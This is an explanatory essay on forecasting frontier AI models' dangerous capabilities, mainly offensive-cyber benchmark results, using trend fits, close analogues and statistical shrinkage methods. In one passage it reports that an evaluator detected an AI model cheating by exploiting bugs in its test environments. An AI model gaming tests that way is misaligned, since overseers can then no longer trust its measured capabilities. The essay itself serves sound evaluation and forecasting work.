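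Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, is the closest of the three to a test of dangerous capability. The forecasts were 55% with the simple set-up and 66% with the best set-ups. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than the survey's participants had collectively expected. This compares the scores with human forecasts, so it doesn't show how far off the 66% forecast was.

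### Predicting averages and single tests

A broad trend usually predicts the average score across many tests better than it predicts the score on any one test. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) related training compute to results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, compute predicted overall performance but not performance on individual tasks.

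Averages are easier to predict because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 15 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will miss by about 3. Errors with a common cause, such as extra training in computer security that the forecaster doesn't know about, don't cancel out.

Later work also found that performance on individual tasks was hard to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. On some tasks, performance jumps suddenly, gets worse as models grow, or gets worse before it improves.

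Ho and colleagues found a similar advantage for combined scores when predicting time horizons. Their index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. One mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and so few points can easily produce a close fit by chance.

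The index also didn't capture some differences between developers. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Dangerous capability tests cover a narrow set of skills, so forecasters should expect larger errors when predicting their results than when predicting general capability.

### Why compute has become a weaker predictor

Forecasters outside the leading companies often don't know how much compute a new model used. Pimpale and colleagues left compute out of their final forecasts because developers no longer publish it for most frontier models. Outside estimates can also be far off. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures.

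*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the capabilities of past models with measurements from their training. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable yet, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California and New York use in their AI laws to identify frontier models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes later stages of training. But the figure applies only to "most" of the models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more.

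Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a third as much compute each year. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would then match one trained two years earlier with nine times as many. A line fitted to compute using models from both years would mix the effect of more compute with the effect of better algorithms. Release date reflects both effects, as long as each continues at about its past pace.

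Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, causes a further problem. It follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the result of pretraining by its loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan's post makes it possible to compare the loss with the final model's score on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. 凤凰网 gives these figures:

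| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss is comparable only between models from the same company. Among the OpenAI models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index after almost identical pretraining. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 22 points would correspond to more than four doublings. Someone forecasting from loss alone would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower.

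*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress therefore came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The separate contribution of each change is hard to estimate because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, developers expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for each task and introduced step-by-step reasoning within the same few months.

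Pretraining loss is still a better input than compute for someone who can see it, because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also proposes using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

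Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss and the same pretraining data have the same capabilities, even when their size and design differ. But developers change their data and later training from one model to the next. Ivanov estimated how much this matters for downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with equal loss, index scores still rose over time, at about half the rate of the best such models' scores (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%). The relationship between loss and capability has also changed recently at OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but capability scores haven't sped up to match.

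Compute still matters to progress. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute may therefore help predict how fast its models will improve, even if the compute used for one training run reveals little about the resulting model.

### Elicitation, saturated tests and average models

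A backtest can understate how wrong a broad estimate will be, partly because elicitation differs. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple set-up, while the best public set-up with the same model got 62.2%. That 29-point gap is about three times the typical error from their backtest. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, it corresponds to about 12 points of capability, more than the offset of +8 in our invented case.

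Elicitation also changes the predicted dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected scores of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best set-ups, but not until January 2028 with the simple one. If testers tried harder with newer models than with older ones, some of the apparent trend comes from their extra effort. A forecaster who wants to know what skilled attackers could do should fit the curve to results from strong set-ups, although these usually differ from model to model, which adds noise.

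A saturated test, on which the best models all score near the maximum, reveals little about which is better. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 52% takes less than 1 point of capability, while going from 95% to 97% takes more than 5. A few faulty questions can hide that much progress. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and according to Understanding AI, legitimate scores can't go much above 93%. A curve that rises to 100% will then predict scores that no model can reach.

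Very hard tests cause the opposite problem, which is more serious for forecasts of danger. Suppose every model so far has a capability of 140 or less and scores below 2%. A test with a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1 would produce such scores, and so would one with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 140 scores 1.8% on either test, but a model at 160 would score 12% on the first and 50% on the second. The forecaster can't tell from the existing scores which test it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Forecasts based on those estimates would predict that models will start to succeed later than they actually do. Adding easier tasks of the same kind helps, because some models will already pass them.

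A trend fitted to all models predicts the score of an average model, while the models that worry governments and developers are usually among the best. Fitting the trend only to the best model at each date or level of compute overcorrects, because the best of a larger group tends to be further above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 models will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 50 about 2.2, so the line could rise just because companies released more models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) recommends fitting a high percentile instead. The 90th percentile stays about 1.3 standard deviations above average however many models there are, though it still depends on which developers publish their results.

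The choice of line also affects how unusual a family looks. In our invented case, the three predecessors scored 8 points above the trend for all models, but this may only be because they came from a leading developer. If a line for leading models runs 10 points higher, the broad forecast for the new model rises from 160 to 170, and the predecessors' average offset becomes −2. Adding the full offset still gives 168, provided the forecaster measures it from the same line. But if the forecaster gives the three noisy scores less than full weight, the forecast moves towards 160 with the line for all models and towards 170 with the line for leading models.

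## Making the narrow estimate from close analogues

To make a narrow estimate, forecasters choose close analogues and average their offsets from the broad trend. The arithmetic is easy. Mistakes usually come from choosing the wrong analogues or overestimating how much evidence a few of them provide.

### Choosing analogues before seeing their scores

Forecasters should list their analogues before looking at the scores. Otherwise they may unintentionally pick the group that supports what they already expect. In our invented case, suppose there are five separate groups of three models, and none truly differs from the trend. Each group's average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the highest of the five averages will typically be about 4 points above the trend by chance alone.

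The features to match are the developer, the training method, the skill, the test conditions and the period. Few past models match on all of them, so forecasters have to decide which matter most.

The closest analogue by developer may not be the closest by release date. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models on AISI's cyber tests. A forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 based only on earlier OpenAI models would have left out that result, but GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The article also reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber skill as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If AISI is right, a rival's recent model can be a better analogue than the same developer's older one.

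Release date also matters within a family. If our three predecessors had offsets of +2, +8 and +14, in order of release, their average would be +8, but the next model's offset might well be higher. Three random numbers would be in rising order one time in six, though, so the pattern is only weak evidence of a trend.

The right analogue for one skill may be wrong for another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches open-weight models with closed models of similar ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. A forecaster interested in long attacks should therefore prefer analogues with results on long tests.

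Differences in test conditions can be larger than differences between models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Testing software has a smaller effect. When METR (2026) switched to new software in January and reran five models on the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These changes were within METR's confidence intervals, though GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software.

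Forecasters should also record which version of a model the testers used. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview with the same name, and it became the first model to complete the simulated network "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Sometimes the closest analogue has no usable score. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. A forecaster can still use the model by calculating its offset under each treatment of cheating and keeping the whole range.

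### Counting attempts and counting models

Testers often run one model many times, which shows how reliably that model succeeds. If its true chance of success is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. The upper bound falls to about 10% after thirty straight failures and about 3% after a hundred. These bounds assume that the failures had no common cause. If the token limit was too low for any run to finish, more runs under the same limit provide almost no new evidence.

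Ten attempts are also too few to rank models that succeed at similar rates. In AISI's tests on "The Last Ones", a 32-step task on a simulated company network, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, their nine successes would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

More attempts don't show how much models differ from one another. Suppose that in our invented case a single attempt gives a score with a standard deviation of 10 around the model's true score. With $m$ models and $n$ attempts on each, the variance of the family's average offset is

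$$\frac{6^2}{m} + \frac{10^2}{mn}$$

The standard error is the square root of this:

| Models | Attempts on each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 2.6 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 30 to 300 on the same three models only lowers the standard error from 3.9 to 3.5, because the forecaster still has only three examples of what the family can produce. Spreading 30 attempts in total over ten models lowers it to 2.6.

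Three models may provide less evidence than that. Developers often release several models built on the same pretraining, and these are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. If our three predecessors' deviations from the family's average had a correlation of 0.5, the three models would give as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 3.5 to 4.9.

The number of different tests matters too. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, but it has far fewer simulated networks, so it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence. Ten runs on one network show how well a model handles that network but provide little evidence about others.

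For our invented case, we return to three independent predecessors with many attempts on each. They give a narrow forecast of 168, with a typical miss of 6.9 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the new model has about a 16% chance of exceeding the threshold of 175.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber trend

Forecasters can also make a narrow estimate from a trend in the dangerous skill itself. AISI does this for cyber attacks. It has timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and estimates how long they would take on the rest. It then fits an exponential curve to the 80% time horizons of the best models at each date.

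In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Its November estimate was 8 months. To check whether the trend depended on any single model, AISI refitted the curve leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. By the end of April 2026, a doubling time of 5.0 months would have raised that to roughly 42 minutes, and one of 4.1 months to roughly 52 minutes. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

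The leave-one-out range gave no warning because it measures only how much the fitted growth rate depends on each past model. If every past model had been exactly on the curve, leaving one out would not have changed the doubling time and the range would have had no width, but the next model could still have landed far from the curve. The range also leaves out the scatter of individual models around the curve, which would have occurred even if growth had continued at the old rate.

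The check also can't detect problems that affect every model, because each version of the fit used the same tasks, the same estimates of human time and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. If the two developers had changed something important about how they built their new models, no earlier model could have shown its effect.

The February revision was a better warning. AISI's estimate had fallen by 3.3 months in one quarter, while the leave-one-out range was only 0.9 months wide. Forecasters can check for this instability with a backtest, in which they hide the most recent models and try to predict them.

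AISI could tell that the new models were above the trend, but not how far. Its longest task takes experts 12 hours, so a model that passes nearly every task could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. Six long tasks are also a small sample. If they were a random selection of all such tasks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, by the same reasoning that gives 26% for ten failures. AISI also has few timings of experts on these tasks. A bigger set of long tasks might have raised or lowered the estimated horizons.

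### Other trends in cyber and software skills

Several other groups have estimated doubling times. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and models from the previous five years, and found a doubling time of about 5 months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later described some limitations of that work, including that each model had only one attempt at each task.

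Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. METR's figures cover a broader range of software tasks. AISI fitted a separate trend to METR's 80% horizons to compare them with its own.

| Estimate | Skill | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
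| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 |
| AISI's fit to METR's data | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 |
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | About 2020 | 5 |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2019 | 6.4 |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2024 | 2.9 |

The choice of period makes more difference here than the choice of skill. AISI's figures since late 2024 correspond to growth of about 5.9 times a year for cyber and 7.2 times for software. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 raises the yearly growth from 2.3 times to 4.3 times in Lyptus's data, and from 3.6 times to 17 times in METR's.

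Forecasters who use a recent period as a narrow reference class should have a reason for its starting date that doesn't come from the scores, because people who search a graph for a point where it gets steeper will often find one even if the growth rate never changed. AISI had such a reason, since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

The newest models in Lyptus's study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were already above both of its trend lines, according to 4o4-ai's summary of the newsletter Import AI. Even the faster of the two rates was therefore too slow for them. Both models came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

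AISI's cyber trend is similar to METR's software trend, which suggests that cyber skills weren't growing at an unusual rate before April. But the two trends cover many of the same models, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data changed AISI's estimate only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This small change may mean that the jump was smaller in general software work than in cyber attacks, but one new model rarely changes the slope of a fitted line much, even when it is far from the line.

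The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of skill. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which implies growth of about 17 times a year instead of 10. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

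Token limits have a similar effect. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex more tokens, its horizon grew by a factor of 3.4. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase would take about ten months. AISI found that recent models benefit most from higher limits, so a trend measured under a fixed limit probably understates how fast models are improving when users can give them more tokens.

### What a predecessor's failure shows

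In AISI's December 2026 results for Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference. With 95% confidence, Astra's true success rate is at least 76%, while even ten failures would limit Sol's to at most 26%.

Someone forecasting Astra's result, however, would have had only Sol's failures. Suppose the forecaster thinks Sol is equally likely to be close to succeeding, with a 5% chance per attempt, or far from it, with a 0.1% chance. Ten failures have a probability of 60% if Sol is close and 99% if it is far. After seeing them, the forecaster should raise the probability that Sol is far only from 50% to 62%. The failures rule out a high success rate for Sol, but they hardly help predict the next model's result.

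Success on a long task can also rise suddenly because the model has to get every step right. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and the model has the same chance of getting past each one:

| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of finishing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would probably fail all ten of ten attempts at a task with dozens of steps, while a successor at 99% would usually succeed. Steady improvement can therefore look like a jump, although real steps differ in difficulty, and one very hard step can stop a model that handles the others easily.

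Tests with partial credit are therefore more useful for forecasting. The AI security company Irregular tested both models without the usual safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, but only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the two models' average success rates on short challenges were much closer than their results on Zero Energy:

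| Type of short challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

A forecaster with these figures would have known that Sol was already a strong model. But two of Astra's scores are at the maximum, so the short challenges can't show how much better Astra was than Sol at those skills.

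Counting completed steps gives a finer measure than counting completed attacks. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps that models completed with ten million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over about 18 months, while the number of completed attacks stayed at zero, according to the summary in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). Step counts also help in comparing models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, but that result alone is compatible with a success rate anywhere from very low to above 40%.

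Still, extrapolating from the average step count would have predicted the first complete attack too late. At the pace of those 18 months, the average would have taken about another year to reach all 32 steps, but Mythos Preview completed the attack in April, two months after Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 had completed 22 steps in its best run, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The best run with a large token budget was a better guide to what the next model could do than the average run with a small one.

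Whether a model fails also depends on how long testers let it work. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median time to break into Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so with a 40-hour limit more than half of its successes would have counted as failures. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Time and cost also help compare models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

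A forecaster shouldn't treat Astra's success rate as its chance of breaking into a defended company, because a set-up error gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI intended, and no security team was watching for intruders. However, AISI thinks these models can probably do more than the test showed. The comparison between the three models is still fair if they all had the same extra access.

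The closest analogue is an unfinished version of the new model. OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cybersecurity, rather than Critical, and could have predicted the same rating for Astra. Instead, it warned in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, based on preliminary tests of Astra itself. Tests of early versions can still mislead, as they did with Mythos Preview, whose later version completed a network that no model had completed before. Developers should therefore treat an unfinished model's failures as provisional and repeat the tests as training continues.

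## Weighting the two estimates by shrinkage

Statisticians have a standard formula for combining a broad estimate with a narrow one. It moves the narrow estimate toward the broad one, an adjustment called shrinkage, and moves it further when the narrow estimate is noisier.

### Deriving the weight

In our invented case, the forecaster wants to estimate the family's true offset, θ, and knows two things about it. One is how families usually behave. Suppose their true offsets centre on zero and vary with a standard deviation of τ, the between-class spread. If they follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), the probability of a given θ, before anyone looks at the predecessors, is proportional to

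$$e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2}$$

The forecaster also knows the average offset of the $n$ predecessors, $\bar{x}$. Such an average scatters around θ with a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the chance of observing $\bar{x}$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(\bar{x}-\theta)^2/(2\sigma^2/n)}$$

By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the two expressions. The product is another bell curve, and its centre is the best estimate of θ. To find the centre, we look for the θ at which the sum of the exponents stops rising:

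$$\frac{\theta}{\tau^2} = \frac{\bar{x}-\theta}{\sigma^2/n}$$

Solving for θ gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta = w\,\bar{x}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here τ² measures how much families really differ from the trend, and σ²/n measures how much an average of $n$ models varies by luck. Their sum is the variance we would expect among the averages of many families, so the weight $w$ is the share of that variance that reflects real differences. If families hardly differed, $w$ would be close to zero, because a high average would nearly always be luck. If they differed a lot, or if the forecaster had many models from each, $w$ would be close to 1.

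The narrow forecast gets weight $w$ and the broad forecast gets $1-w$. The remaining uncertainty about θ has a variance of $w\sigma^2/n$, which is always smaller than the variance from using either source alone.

### The weight in the invented case

Suppose τ is 5. With σ = 6 and three predecessors, the weight is

$$w = \frac{25}{25+36/3} = \frac{25}{37} \approx 0.68$$

The average offset of 8 shrinks to 5.4, and the forecast is 165.4.

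To see how far off this forecast might be, we add the new model's own scatter of 36 to the remaining variance in the family's average. That variance is 25 using the trend alone, 12 using the family alone and 8.1 using both. The square root of each total is the predictive standard deviation:

| Evidence used | Forecast | Predictive standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 160 | 7.8 | 3% |
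| Family alone | 168 | 6.9 | 16% |
| Both | 165.4 | 6.6 | 7% |

The trend's forecast is now 1.9 standard deviations below the threshold, because we count both the scatter of individual models and the family's unknown offset. It was 2.5 when we counted only the scatter.

Combining the two estimates reduces the typical forecast error by only about 4% compared with using the family alone, because most of the uncertainty comes from how the new model will differ from its family, and no weighting can remove that. But it lowers the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold from 16% to 7%, mainly because the centre of the forecast moves down by 2.6 points.

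The weight depends on the number of analogues. If their average offset were 8 in each case, the results would be:

| Analogues | Weight on the narrow evidence | Forecast | Predictive standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 163.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 165.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 167.0 | 6.3 |

Even a single analogue gets a weight of 0.41, because families differ from the trend nearly as much as individual models differ from their family.

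### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the trend, σ and τ as known. Forecasters have to estimate all three, and estimating τ is hard enough to need a model of its own.

An error in the trend line matters more when it affects only the new model than when it affects every date. Suppose the line is 4 points too high at every date. The trend's forecast is then 4 points too high, but the predecessors' offsets were measured from the same line, so most of the error cancels and the combined forecast is only 1.3 points too high. If the line is right for the predecessors but 4 points too high for the new model, because progress has slowed, all three forecasts are 4 points too high. If errors of this second kind had a standard deviation of 4, the combined forecast's predictive standard deviation would rise from 6.6 to about 7.8.

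Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, gives an example in which the broad evidence is precise. A pregnant physicist knew from a sonogram that she was having twin boys, and asked Efron how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had said that a third of twins are. Identical twins are always the same sex, while fraternal twins are the same sex only half the time, so the sonogram raises the probability from a third to a half. The doctor's figure came from perhaps millions of births. In *Rejoinder* (2010), Efron adds that we would feel differently about the figure if it had come from three earlier sets of twins. A trend fitted to a few dozen models has an amount of evidence somewhere between these extremes.

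The formula also requires that the predecessors be independent, and that they and the new model be representative of the family. If the predecessors share so much that they provide only as much information as 1.5 independent models, σ²/n doubles to 24, the weight falls to 0.51 and the forecast falls to 164.1. The family must also be exchangeable with the families used to estimate τ, meaning that before seeing the scores, the forecaster has no reason to expect it to be further above the trend than the others.

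### The James–Stein result

The derivation above starts from an assumption about how families vary. In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein found that shrinkage can reduce errors even without such an assumption. He and a student, Willard James, published a specific formula in 1961.

Suppose we have one noisy average for each of $N$ cases, all with the same noise variance $\sigma_0^2$, and want to estimate the $N$ true values. The obvious estimate for each case is its own average, $z_i$. The James–Stein estimate moves it toward the average of all the cases, $\bar{z}$:

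$$\hat\mu_i = \bar{z} + \left(1-\frac{(N-3)\,\sigma_0^2}{S}\right)(z_i-\bar{z})$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared distances between the individual averages and $\bar{z}$. The expression in large brackets serves as the weight $w$. If the cases differ only by luck, $S$ will be about $(N-1)\sigma_0^2$, the expression will be close to zero, and every estimate will be close to $\bar{z}$. If the real differences are large, $S$ will be much larger and each estimate will stay close to its individual average.

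James and Stein proved that if the noise is independent and normally distributed, this formula has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages for four or more cases, whatever the true values are. Three cases are enough if we shrink toward a fixed point chosen in advance. Efron (2023) writes in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* that statisticians were shocked that the formula always did better, because their methods had relied on the obvious estimate for two centuries.

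Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested the formula on baseball. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their batting averages, the share of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. Forty-five attempts are few, so luck accounted for most of the differences between players. The formula gave a player's own record a weight of only 0.21. Five of the players show the effect:

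| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken forecast | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Efron and Morris measured errors on a transformed scale that makes the noise about equal for all players. The total squared error was 17.56 with the players' own averages and 5.01 with the shrunken forecasts, a reduction of 71%. Shrinkage improved the forecasts for 15 of the 18 players. Three years earlier, the statistician John Tukey had said that shrinkage would not reduce the error by more than 10% in practical problems. Efron and Morris wrote that they had considered only the three examples in their paper, so they had not searched for favourable data.

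Clemente's hits should affect the forecast for Munson even though the two men batted independently, a result many readers found strange. Those hits provide evidence about the average player and about how much players differ, and both help in judging how much of Munson's poor start was bad luck.

Forecasters shouldn't expect shrinkage to reduce error as much as it does in baseball. When the bell-curve assumptions hold and we know τ, shrinkage removes a share $1-w$ of the narrow estimate's expected squared error. In our invented case, that share is 32%, which lowers the expected squared error from 12 to 8.1. With ten analogues, the share is only 13%.

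The estimates can also shrink toward a line instead of a single average, as they do when a forecaster uses a broad trend. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a chapter from a textbook by Efron, uses the example of kidney function in 157 healthy volunteers, which declines with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the line predicts −1.46 for that age. If the noise in each score has a variance of 1, the formula gives the volunteer's own score a weight of 0.70 and estimates his kidney function at −0.45. For a new 55-year-old who has not taken the tests, the forecast is the line's −1.46, just as a forecaster with no analogues has to use the trend.

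### The same formula in insurance and official statistics

Actuaries arrived at the same weight in a different way. American insurers had long set premiums by taking a weighted average of the existing rate and the customer's own claims record, and they called the weight on the claims record its credibility. The method worked well, but its theoretical justification was incomplete, and Bühlmann (1965) supplied a general one in *Experience Rating and Credibility*. He was interested in, among other cases, customers whose only suitable class is too small for reliable statistics. Forecasters face a similar problem with a new AI model that has only three predecessors.

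Bühlmann showed that the best weight on $n$ years of claims is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{\text{average variance within a customer's record}}{\text{variance between customers' true averages}}$$

This is our $w$ with $k = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. In our invented case, $k$ is 36/25 = 1.44, so the trend counts for as much as 1.44 extra analogues with an offset of zero. The three real analogues have an average offset of 8, so the overall average is 24/4.44, or 5.4 again.

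He proved that no other fixed weighting of the two sources has a lower expected squared error, whatever their distributions. If the distributions are normal, no rule of any kind does better.

Bühlmann also gave a reason for shrinking that doesn't depend on squared error. He wanted the premiums from each group of customers with the same claims record to cover that group's claims. For a forecaster, this means being right on average across all families with the same test results. Among many families whose three tested models averaged +8, the true offsets would average 5.4, so predicting +8 for all of them would be too high by 2.6 points on average.

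This version of credibility theory assumes that a customer's risk stays the same from year to year. Bühlmann thought that actuaries should also study risks that follow a trend. The equivalent assumption fails for a family of AI models if each generation is further above the broad trend than the last. The average of past offsets will then be too low for the next model.

Government statisticians use the formula to estimate incomes in small places. Rao and Molina, in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*, describe how Robert Fay and Roger Herriot did this in 1979 with the 1970 US census. The census asked only 20% of people about income, so in a place with 100 residents the estimate of average income had a standard error of about 30%. Fay and Herriot predicted each place's income from a regression on county income and, where available, tax records and house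 values. They then used the weight $w$ to average the prediction with the place's own sample estimate. If the two are equally uncertain for a place with 200 residents, each gets half the weight, and the result is about as accurate as the sample estimate for a place with 400 residents.

A special census in 1973 made it possible to check the estimates. For 17 places with fewer than 500 people, the average errors were:

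| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| The place's own sample | 28.6% |
| The county's income | 31.6% |
| Weighted estimate | 22.0% |

The weighted estimate did better than either the sample or the county figure, although part of the gain may have come from the tax and housing data. The "true" figures used for the check were too low, because the special census didn't fill in missing incomes as the 1970 census had. In 7 of the 17 places, the weighted estimate was further from the truth than the sample alone. In one of them, the sample was off by 61%, the county figure by almost 100%, and the weighted estimate by 79%.

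Like forecasters of AI models, Fay and Herriot had to estimate both the regression and the spread around it. Rao and Molina add a term to the expected squared error for each of these estimates, and both terms get smaller as the number of places grows. Several states had more than 500 small places, but a forecaster with only a dozen model families can't ignore the extra terms, so the predictive standard deviation of 6.6 in our invented case is a lower limit.

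### When the new model is exceptional

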